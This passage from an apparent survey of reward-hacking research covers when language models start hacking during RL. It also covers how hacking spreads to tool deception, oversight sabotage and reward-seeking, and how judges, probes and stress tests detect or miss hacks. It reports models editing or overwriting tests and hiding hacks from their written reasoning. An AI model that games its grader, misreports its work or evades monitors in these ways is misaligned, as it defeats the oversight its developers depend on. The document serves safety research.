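SimHack's average error looks slightly better than it should because one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero for both methods. Deng and colleagues assign the final step to any run that never reaches onset, so most real and simulated runs of that recipe presumably never did. Without that recipe, the average error is about 13%, which is still good.

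The method's requirements are a bigger limitation. Someone must already have found and labelled the hack in earlier runs on the same pool of puzzles, so the method can't warn of a loophole that nobody has found. It also needs a precise estimate of the starting behaviour. To get one, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 992 puzzles, about ten times as many rollouts as a full 400-step run produces.

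### What brings onset forward or delays it

The initial hack rate alone doesn't determine how soon hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues found that some models hacked more often before training but took longer to reach a 50% hack rate, while others started with very little hacking and then picked it up quickly.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with starting hack rates near zero can differ greatly in how readily they learn to hack. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could also edit the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% happened to be hacks, before running reinforcement learning again. These models still almost never hacked at the start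 of reinforcement learning, but several began to within 100 steps, and two peaked at hack rates of 80–90%. Llama-3.1-8B still didn't learn the hack.

Generating more rollouts per puzzle also made hacking start earlier in Deng and colleagues' runs. They point out that more attempts give the model more chances to find a rare hack. The advantage formula also contributes, because a lone success gets an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 but 7.9 in a group of 64. If the update averages over rollouts, going from 16 to 64 roughly doubles how strongly it is expected to reinforce a rare hack on a puzzle the model can't solve. Developers often use larger groups to help a model find rare correct solutions, but this also helps it find hacks.

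Ordering the puzzles from easy to hard, a common practice, caused hacking to start earlier than many of the alternatives did. This is compatible with the finding that easier puzzles delay hacking, because an easier set contains more puzzles that the model can solve, while an easy-first order only saves the hard ones for later. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest solutions then become scarce just when the model needs them to compete with hacks. Wong and colleagues recommend either ordering the puzzles by difficulty or using easier ones. Their experiments support using easier puzzles, but they didn't test ordering them by difficulty.

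Deng and colleagues used SimHack to compare possible orderings of the training tasks and chose four of their own designs for real training. With these, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings (random, easy first, most hackable first and most hackable last). The share of correct, unhacked answers before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The delay is impressive given that the tasks and the reward stayed the same, but the result comes from one loophole and one pool of puzzles. Reordering also leaves the loophole open, so a long enough run may still end in hacking.

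SimHack can also rank puzzles by how strongly a hack on one of them spreads to the rest. In the environment where models could hard-code the examples from the prompt, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass those examples were fairly common at first, and blatant hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate, though someone reviewing early rollouts could easily have dismissed it as too rare to matter.

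### When hacking disappears and comes back

The calculations so far assume that hacking only grows. But in a number of long runs in the UK replication, Golechha and colleagues saw the model learn to hack, its reward collapse to nearly zero, and the model learn to hack again, more robustly, with further training. They call this "double ascent". The clearest example was Olmo 32B on APPS, another collection of programming problems. They don't know why it happens and say it is unusual in this kind of training, so it could be a quirk of their set-up.

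During the collapse, the hack rate alone would have looked like a recovery. Developers could have told the difference from the reward, because a model that had gone back to solving problems would still have earned some. They should therefore check that honest solutions have increased before treating a drop in hacking as an improvement.

In Wu and Tang's runs, the models turned to honest attempts during the lull, but it lasted only about 15 steps before hacking returned in a more effective form. Beigi and colleagues found that hacking could also rebound quickly after a period of training on the correct reward, once the flawed reward came back.

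A short period with no detected hacks is also statistically weak evidence that the hack is gone. Suppose a perfect monitor finds no hacks in ten steps of 256 rollouts. The true hack rate could still be as high as about 0.12% (the 95% upper limit), which is above the 0.09% at which Qwen3-4B started. So ten clean steps aren't enough to tell whether a model has lost the hack or is about to learn it for the first time. If the monitor is imperfect, the model may also have moved to a form of the hack that the monitor misses.

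A single lull in hacking therefore doesn't justify switching off the monitor or treating the current checkpoint as clean while the loophole remains open. Longer lulls can last, as in the four runs on easy puzzles that ended without hacking taking over and changed little when training continued to 800 steps. The model could earn plenty of reward without hacking in those runs, so their lulls are more reassuring than one in a run where the model still fails most of its tasks.

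## Does the wider misbehaviour arrive with the hacking or later?

Advice to catch a hack before it generalizes assumes that the wider misbehaviour comes after the hacking. Most experiments on the spread of misbehaviour can't test this, because they measured it only once, after the model had learned to hack. A few measured it repeatedly during training, though they looked at different kinds of misbehaviour.

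### Misbehaviour measured during a run

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. The copy with a weak grader, which didn't detect when the model changed the unit tests, was hacking about 80% of the time by the end of training. The copy with a stricter grader attempted hacks close to 0% of the time.

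The team then tested both copies for subtler misbehaviour at successive training steps. In the "tool deception" test, the model gets questions it could answer only with a tool it doesn't have, and the score is how often it confidently answers anyway. In "oversight sabotage", the model works towards a goal that conflicts with safety oversight. For example, it might have to make software more efficient and could do so by removing safety checks. Both kinds of misbehaviour became more common over training in the copy that hacked and less common in the copy that didn't.

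Deception declined in the second copy, so ordinary training on these tasks was making the model less deceptive. Comparing the hacking copy with its own starting point would therefore understate the effect and make it seem to begin later than it did. A developer usually has only one run to watch, and in that run a deception rate that stays level could already be a bad sign.

Wang and colleagues describe the direction of these curves but don't give rates for individual steps, and they report the hack rate only for the end of the run. The experiment therefore shows that the two copies diverged during training, but not whether deception started to rise when 1% of rollouts were hacks or when half were.

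On the study's main misalignment test, the hacking copy scored 0% even at the end. That test uses 44 prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counts only answers that are malicious or that promote illegal or unethical acts. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that the hacking hadn't led to wider misbehaviour. The apparent delay between the two depends heavily on which misbehaviour is measured.

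The UK replication compares the two more directly. For one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, trained beforehand on documents about hacks, Golechha and colleagues scored misalignment at every checkpoint and plotted it alongside the hack rate. They don't say whether one curve led the other or list the values at each step. Training on the documents hadn't significantly raised the model's misalignment before reinforcement learning began. But this model's no-hack baseline also drifted, so part of any early rise may have nothing to do with the hack. Even a clear lag would be evidence from only one run of one small model.

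All the team's other misalignment scores come from one checkpoint per run, which the researchers picked by hand just after hacking peaked. This is a sensible way to test whether hacking leads to wider misbehaviour, but it provides little evidence about when, and it could miss a late effect. GPT-OSS 120B showed almost no extra misalignment at its chosen checkpoint, and nobody knows whether it would have shown more after another hundred steps.

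In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the misalignment that came from the documents alone appeared before the hacking, so no alarm based on the hack rate could have warned of it.

Misalignment is harder to measure at late checkpoints, where the model may also be less coherent, because a confused answer can look like a malicious one. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect advice, both misalignment and incoherence grew as training went on. They therefore reported the latest checkpoint at which less than 5% of answers were incoherent. A plot of misbehaviour over a whole run needs a similar correction, or the curve may keep rising only because more answers are incoherent.

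### Measuring whose preferences the model follows

Reward-seeking might also spread, and researchers have measured it at several stages of a large training run. It is hard to measure because a model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) get around this by changing what the model believes about its grader. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

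Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers instead train the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the preference as a fact. The procedure for a harmless matter of coding style goes like this:

1. Make two copies of a checkpoint.
2. Train the first copy on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops.
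3. Train the second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when the other authority prefers them)

The gap ranges from +100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader to −100 for one that always follows the other authority. The second copy is needed because a model might use more comprehensions just from reading a lot about them, or because it infers that users like them too. Both copies read about both styles, so these effects should largely cancel out.

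Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew, as they describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the research. They trained versions of GPT-OSS 120B to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each version sided most strongly with the authority it had learned to flatter. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. The hacking version of GPT-OSS 120B averaged a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned the hacking less deeply.

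The GPT-OSS result links learning to hack with reward-seeking, but it is a before-and-after comparison. To see what happens during a run, the researchers tested intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed fairly flat, which rules out a general change in how the model treats authority. This wouldn't by itself rule out that later checkpoints simply learn more from the documents.

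The team also measured honesty at an early and a late checkpoint. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool it needed to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
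|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed was rewarded, rather than simply reducing it. An ordinary honesty test might have shown an improvement if the model had assumed the test rewarded honest answers. A second evaluation, in which the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern of a small gap early and a large one late.

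These comparisons are by stage of training, not hack rate, so they don't show whether reward-seeking came before, with or after hacking. Either can occur without the other. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can hack out of narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeker can also behave well as long as the grader is accurate.

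Reward-seeking might come before the hacking, because a model that already tries to work out what its grader checks seems more likely to find a loophole and use it. One observation fits this order. Højmark and colleagues mention that snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training already speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their output to it. If this order is common, a developer who stops a hack as soon as it appears will still have a reward-seeking model.

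Repeating the measurement throughout a run would be laborious because each point on the coding-style trend needs six retrained copies for every pair of authorities, two for each of the three style features. Reading the model's reasoning takes less work but misses some cases. On the team's targeted evaluations, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

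### The attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3

In December 2026, a pseudonymous researcher tried the same method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, as a project for ARENA, an AI safety training course. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate. RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as test results.

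One course project on a less capable model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does make it harder to assume that reinforcement learning automatically increases reward-seeking. The range of training tasks could explain the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse, because working out what a grader rewards helps on every task, not just one kind. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. OpenAI hasn't published the mix of tasks it used for o3, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

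Reinforcement learning does change a related behaviour in Olmo 3. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measures how often the model writes that it suspects a test. The rate was only about 1% during pretraining. It rose sharply when the model learned from example answers, collapsed when the model trained on preferences between pairs of answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate.

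Olmo seems to have become more prone to suspecting a test without becoming more prone to obeying a grader. Comparing just two checkpoints is also risky. This trait rose, fell and rose again, so it would have seemed to grow, shrink or hardly change depending on which two someone picked.

### Whether internal features warn earlier

Misbehaviour that is still too rare to show up in tests may leave visible traces inside the model. Wang and colleagues found "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features (2.1 million in this case), many of which people can interpret. They started with the features whose activity had increased most after harmful training. The most influential, the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters.

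In the study's clearest example of an early warning, the researchers trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with varying proportions of bad ones. The persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples (300) were malicious, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and with 75% for insecure code.

But this lead is measured in the share of bad data, not in training time. Each point is a separate model trained on a fixed set of examples, and nobody tracked the feature through a reinforcement learning run. We can roughly convert the lead into steps if we assume that the hack rate acts like the share of bad examples, which is untested. If the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.1 per step, the hack rate takes about 18 steps to go from 5% to 25%, and 40 to go from 5% to 75%. If growth instead accelerates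 in line with GRPO's average update, and the climb from 0.09% to 50% still takes 70 steps, those figures fall to about 6 and 11. A warning of 40 steps would be very useful, but one of 6 steps could easily fall between two saved checkpoints.

The evidence on reward hacking itself is more ambiguous. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples of hacked coding answers. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet its persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest attempts. The researchers call this suggestive evidence of an early warning. But the model had already become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, so the feature may have reflected existing misbehaviour that the main test missed rather than misbehaviour still to come.

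A developer who watched only the persona feature could also miss the kind of spread that OpenAI observed in the o3-mini hacking run. Strengthening that feature made GPT-4o invent facts and sabotage oversight more often, but it didn't increase deception about tools, one of the two behaviours that rose during the run. Strengthening a separate "deception" feature did increase it.

In this study, the average activity of the most relevant features on a single prompt was enough to separate aligned from misaligned models, so a developer could test every checkpoint with little computation. It is less clear whether the reading would stay reliable, because the study compared models before and after only a brief period of training. Wang and colleagues warn that longer training could change a model's internal representations enough to require different tools.

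### Tracing a trait to the pressure behind it

Deception might grow during a run because of a hackable environment, some other task, or training in general, and a plot of misbehaviour over time can't be used to tell which. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for separating such causes. It is meant to measure how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The paper, co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tests the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups. If it works well on large runs, a developer could use it to find out which pressure to remove before deciding what to repair.

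A separate framework from the previous month shows how this kind of accounting can work. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a language model, it is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a particular answer shows it, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The first term is large when training favours answers that show the trait, whether or not the reward depends on it. The second term covers changes in s for the same answer. It is zero for any trait that researchers can score from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it.

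Suppose one update raises the hack rate from 10% to 15%, and that 60% of hacks but only 5% of honest attempts include a false claim to have solved the task. If nothing else changes, the rate of false claims rises from 10.5% to 13.25%. The increase of 2.75 points is the 5-point rise in hacking multiplied by the 55-point difference in false claims. The grader never rewards the false claims themselves, but they become more common in the same update as the hacks because they often accompany them.

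Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate evaluation. The equation closely matched the growth of this behaviour over 100 updates. However, it can only account for growth that has already happened, because calculating ω requires the checkpoint from after the update.

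Two kinds of spread may have different timing. Misbehaviour inside the hacked rollouts, like the false claims in the example, should grow at the same steps as the hack. Framing a colleague can't happen in those rollouts, because the programming puzzles don't involve colleagues. That behaviour can only change indirectly, when an update that favours hacking also alters how the model acts elsewhere. The equation can measure such a change but doesn't predict whether it will come early or late.

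Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout hacks, so once all rollouts hack, the reward for hacking can't cause misbehaviour to spread any further. Misbehaviour that first appeared long after that point would need another cause.

### How wide the gap could be

None of these experiments gives the delay between hacking and wider misbehaviour as a number of steps. In the UK runs that became misaligned, the scores show misbehaviour already present just after hacking peaked, so any delay was no longer than the time hacking took to reach its peak. The delay could also have been zero, and in the models that the documents had already made worse, some of the misbehaviour came before the hacking. The o3-mini curves are compatible with a delay or with none.

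Even a visible gap could be an artefact of measurement. The UK rates for framing a colleague are all whole percentages, which is consistent with about 100 trials per checkpoint. If this kind of misbehaviour always occurred at one-fifth of the hack rate, with no delay, its rate would be 1% when 5% of rollouts were hacks. A test with 100 trials would then have a 37% chance of finding no misbehaviour, while a good monitor would find most of the roughly 13 hacks in a training step with 256 rollouts. At a hack rate of 10%, the test would still have a 13% chance of finding nothing. A plot of the two curves would therefore often show hacking beginning first, even though both had risen together from the start.

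To measure a real gap between the start of hacking and the start of wider misbehaviour, researchers would need many closely spaced checkpoints, a no-hack run scored at the same steps, and far more trials. It takes about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and about 3,000 if it occurs 0.1% of the time. Hacks can be counted in the rollouts that training already produces, but these trials need extra compute. Golechha and colleagues have published checkpoints from their runs, so others could do some of this work without repeating the training.

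For now, developers can't safely rely on misbehaviour tests to decide when to stop a hack. By the time a test detects wider misbehaviour, that misbehaviour may have been spreading for as long as the model has been hacking. The hack rate is an earlier signal and takes less work to measure, provided that a monitor can detect the hack while it is still rare.

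## What can detect hacking while a run is still going?

A monitor's recall is the share of hacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest rollouts it flags. Early in a run, almost every rollout is honest, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false flags than true ones.

### When nearly every rollout is honest

Suppose a language-model judge with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 rollouts, of which 10 (0.1%) are hacks. It flags 9 of the hacks and about 200 of the other rollouts, so only about one flag in 23 is correct. The table repeats the calculation for other hack rates.

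| Hack rate | Hacks flagged | Honest rollouts flagged | Share of all rollouts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 2.0% | none |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 2.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 2.9% | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 10.8% | 83% |

At a hack rate of 0.1%, the judge raises only nine more flags than it would in a run with no hacks. That is too few to distinguish from random variation, which has a standard deviation of about 14. At 1%, it raises 88 more, which is over six standard deviations, although more than two-thirds of the flags are still false. A rising flag rate can therefore show that hacking has begun well before individual flags are reliable.

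Collecting 10,000 rollouts takes 39 steps at 256 per step. That may be too slow, because the hack rate goes from 1% to 50% in 21 steps if hacking accelerates as in the earlier calculation. Collecting rollouts over ten steps is a reasonable compromise. Ten steps normally produce about 51 false flags, give or take 7, and a hack rate of 1% raises the total number of flags by about 22.

The trend in the share of rollouts flagged is only informative if the false-alarm rate stays constant. If honest answers become longer or harder to follow and the false-alarm rate drifts from 2% to 3%, the share flagged rises as much as if 1.1% of rollouts had become hacks. Reading a sample of flagged rollouts can distinguish the two cases, because twenty of them should contain about six hacks if the hack rate is 1% and none if only the honest answers have changed.

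Counting flags separately for each environment can reveal a hack even sooner. Suppose the 10,000 rollouts come from 100 environments and all ten hacks come from one of them. That environment gets about 11 flags, while the others get about two each. An environment with no hacks would reach ten flags by chance less than one time in 10,000. This helps when a large training mix contains a few flawed tasks, but not in the LeetCode environment, where every puzzle has the same flaw.

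### Held-out tests and fixed rules

Held-out tests are tests that the model can't see or edit. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones is suspicious. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried this in *EvilGenie* on 154 hard programming problems. They gave OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI folders where these coding agents could read and change the visible tests.

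Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The other three were heuristics, shortcuts that give the right answer for many inputs without solving the problem in general.

The held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every test because the tests for that problem covered too little. Some of Claude Code's attempts to hard-code answers failed even the visible tests, so a check limited to passing submissions would have skipped them.

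A fixed rule flags a known exploit, such as any change to a test file. Rules take almost no compute, but how much they catch depends on which hack the model finds. Codex and Claude Code hacked only by hard-coding answers, so a rule against editing tests would have caught none of their hacks. In a different environment, from *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 98% of the shortcuts in tasks with editable tests involved changing the tests.

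Rules can also flag harmless behaviour. Gemini deleted the test script in several of the *EvilGenie* tasks, but only after solving the problem correctly, apparently because it had been trained to clean up after itself. Rules can also miss a hack that is written slightly differently. A search for "def run_tests" would find the example hack from the LeetCode environment but miss the line "run_tests = print", which has the same effect.

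### Language-model judges

A language model acting as a judge can recognise a hack that nobody wrote a rule for. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 read each problem and the final solution. It wrongly flagged 1% of the honest solutions and missed 16.7% of the hacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also missed 16.7% of hacks with its own detection method on more complex tasks, but its false alarm rate was 4.6%.

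The miss rate in *EvilGenie* is very uncertain because the judge missed two of only twelve hacks. The true rate could be between about 2% and 48%. Both misses came from a problem with an incorrect test, and the judge couldn't see the tests, so the hack may have looked like an ordinary mistake. People also didn't review every solution the judge passed, so it may have missed more. The researchers expect judges to do worse on large software projects than on short contest problems.

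Judges have done much worse during training. In earlier 200-step LeetCode runs by Wong and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each rollout once, without reasoning first. It identified hacks with 67% accuracy on held-out data but only about 50% during training. It still caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks, so most of its errors must have been false alarms.

If hacks are rare, those figures imply the judge flagged about half of the honest rollouts. Among 10,000 rollouts, a rise in the hack rate from zero to 1% would add about 40 flags to the usual 5,000, which is less than the random variation in the number of flags. A monitor with this many false positives is of little use even for following a trend, despite its high recall.

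The judge did poorly on long answers, comments that misdescribed the code, and replacement tests that looked real but could never fail. In the later experiments, Wong and colleagues used a larger judge, Qwen3 235B, which also missed hacks more often when they came with comments or explanations. The correlations were weak, no stronger than −0.12, so comments and explanations account for only a small part of the judge's failures.

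The researchers gave the later judge a general description of reward hacking without mentioning the loophole, as a developer facing an unknown hack would have to. But they set its threshold using labelled rollouts from the same environment, because they found it hard to calibrate otherwise. They chose a false-alarm rate of 5%. Before training, when 0.09% of rollouts are hacks, that means more than 50 false flags for every real hack.

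### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model writes. It doesn't need a second language model, and it can flag hacking before an answer is finished. Jiang and colleagues built probes for Qwen3-8B, which had up to three attempts at each programming problem and could see the test results between attempts.

The main probe gives every token a score based on activity in two of the model's layers, then averages the eight highest scores. A single suspicious line can therefore trigger it even if the rest of the answer looks normal. A combined detector, which can run at the end of a turn, uses both probe scores and simple features of the finished code and tests. It takes 8 milliseconds and reaches an AUC of 0.997. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer to the same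 problem, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This could make individual flags far more trustworthy. If the scores for hacks and honest answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.997 could catch about 79% of hacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the example with 10,000 rollouts and 10 hacks, it would flag about eight hacks and ten honest rollouts. However, real scores may have more extreme values than a bell curve, and a live monitor needs one threshold that works across all problems.

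A detector's accuracy also depends on how its training data is labelled. Jiang and colleagues labelled 173,561 series of attempts in two ways, marking either every attempted shortcut or only those that got a wrong solution past the visible tests. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained with only the successful shortcuts marked had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for recognising attempts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Marking every attempt raised the range to 0.96–0.998.

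A monitor trained only on successful hacks could miss the start of a run like Wu and Tang's, where the models first rewrote the tests in ways that mostly failed. It may also be unable to distinguish failed cheating from honest work, since a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same label as one that never tried.

*HackTrace* needed many labels and got most of them from another language model, GPT-5.4, which was given the original tests, the changes and the results. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) avoids this labelling by training a monitor on the internal activations of two models, one trained on harmless data and one trained entirely on hacks. Such a monitor may learn to tell the two models apart rather than to recognise a hack in a single answer.

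A probe can also become less reliable as the model changes. In the earlier LeetCode runs, a probe with an initial AUC of 0.99 labelled only 80% of rollouts correctly once its output affected the reward.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may include a plan to cheat. Developers can search it for words related to hacking or give it to a judge. Both methods work only if the reasoning mentions the hack. Neither method works on the Qwen3-4B runs, because Wong and colleagues trained that model without written reasoning.

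In the UK replication, as already noted, Golechha and colleagues found that models more often hacked without saying so under a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference copy. This KL penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers. As the survey by Wang and colleagues sets it out, training with this penalty maximises

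average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference copy)

The KL term averages ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference copy) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets how strongly training penalizes differences.

The UK team compared training Olmo 7B without a penalty (β = 0) and with one (β = 0.02). The hack rates were similar, but the penalty runs had substantially more hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention. In these cases, the model worked on a genuine algorithm in its reasoning and then submitted a hack, although its instructions emphasised that the reasoning must match the answer. Olmo 32B showed the same difference. The researchers don't claim that the penalty causes the unmentioned hacks, because they haven't repeated these comparisons with more random seeds.

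One possible explanation is that the penalty applies to every token. The reference copy is unlikely to write a long plan to cheat, so leaving the plan out reduces the penalty, while the hack itself takes only a few lines. But the penalty can't fully explain the behavior, because Olmo 32B also hacked without mentioning it in the runs that combined synthetic documents with a prompt about the hacks, apparently without the penalty (β = 0). In the other three models, mentions of hacking tracked the hack rate.

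A search for suspicious words would therefore have caught hacking in some of these models and missed it in others. Developers can also accidentally weaken this kind of monitoring by training on the model's reasoning, which may teach the model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but in 2026 it discovered that misconfigurations had caused it in a fraction of its runs.

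### Changing the answer to test the grader

Evaluator Stress Tests check whether a high score depends on something that shouldn't matter. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, designed the language version for runs where a language model grades the answers. It works as follows:

1. Take an answer and the score that the grader gave it.
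2. Make five versions with the same content but a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points.
3. Make five versions with the same format but paraphrased or condensed content.
4. Check automatically that the versions keep the original meaning, with a person reviewing doubtful cases.
5. Grade all the versions and calculate how far the score drops on average for each kind of change.

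The test statistic is

G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

and the system flags an answer if G is above 0.6. In one example from the paper, a clear summary loses 0.08 when its format changes and 0.15 when its content changes. G is 0.35, so it passes. A repetitive answer full of bullet points loses 0.31 from the change of format but gains 0.12 from the change of content. The formula gives 1.6, which is outside its stated range of 0 to 1 but clearly above the threshold.

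During training, the full system adds two detectors. One raises an alarm when the grader's scores stop agreeing with human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Together they had 74.2% precision (the share of flags that are correct) and 78.6% recall on tasks such as summarising and answering questions. A version for games and simulated robots had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall.

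The language system gave warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality, in runs of ten checkpoints. But the alarm timings are hard to reconcile with the paper's procedure, because it reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration yet reports alarms at the third and fourth.

The precision also depends on how common gaming is. About 17% of the language answers gamed the grader. If 0.1% had, and the false-alarm rate stayed at the reported 6.2%, only about one flag in 80 would be correct.

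A more basic limit is that the stress test alone caught only 11–18% of exploits that survive reformatting, such as invented citations. Overwriting a test function would also survive reformatting. A stress test for code would need to change something that only a hack depends on. For example, a developer could rerun a finished answer after secretly renaming the grader's function. An honest solution would still pass, but a replacement run_tests() would no longer work.

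### Training a detector against a hacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, produce new exploits on purpose so that a detector can learn from them. Their method also assumes that the grader is a model, in this case a reward model trained on human preferences:

1. Freeze the reward model so that it doesn't change.
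2. Train a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from it.
3. Train a small classifier, the Auditor, to distinguish people's preferred answers from the Hacker's exploits. It reads the reward model's internal activity, not the text of the answer.
4. Reward the Hacker for getting past the Auditor, and update the Auditor when the Hacker succeeds too often. Keep a store of older exploits so that the Auditor doesn't forget them.
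5. Freeze the Auditor and use it while training the real model.

The Hacker can also write good answers, so the researchers need a way to pick out exploits. They look for answers that score higher than the one people preferred, but whose internal representations don't point in the direction that separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

In the last stage, the real model's reward is the original score multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. With γ = 3, the setting that worked best for code, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 73% of its reward and one with A = 0.2 keeps less than 1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, this penalty reduced cheating on coding tasks from 56.9% to 18.4%, which is still well above the 3.8% rate before reinforcement learning.

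Beigi and colleagues report that the Auditor wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine code answers and missed 5.2% of exploits. Elsewhere they report an AUC of 0.84 on code. These results can't come from the same set of answers, because error rates that low would require an AUC of at least 0.89. The Auditor's performance evidently depends on which answers it judges. On code, an Auditor trained on flattery had an AUC of only 0.58, and one trained on needlessly long answers had 0.55. Both are little better than guessing, so a coding run would need an Auditor trained on coding hacks.

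Many coding runs couldn't use this method as is because they are graded by unit tests, which have no internal activity to read. A developer could instead train a probe on the coding model and use a similar Hacker to supply it with new exploits.

### Reviewing the environments

Developers can also review the training environment for flaws, before or during a run. They might find that a model can edit its own tests, or that a task is impossible to solve without cheating. This can catch a problem before any rollout contains a hack.

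Anthropic started building its monitoring tools with Claude Sonnet 3.7. It detected that model's tendency to hack only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. A person then had to decide what to do about each flagged environment.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. This figure doesn't measure how many of those environments a model had exploited.

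Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't give the share of flags that were wrong, but frequent false alarms could explain the dismissals. A reviewer who has seen 20 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect another and may give the next case less attention.

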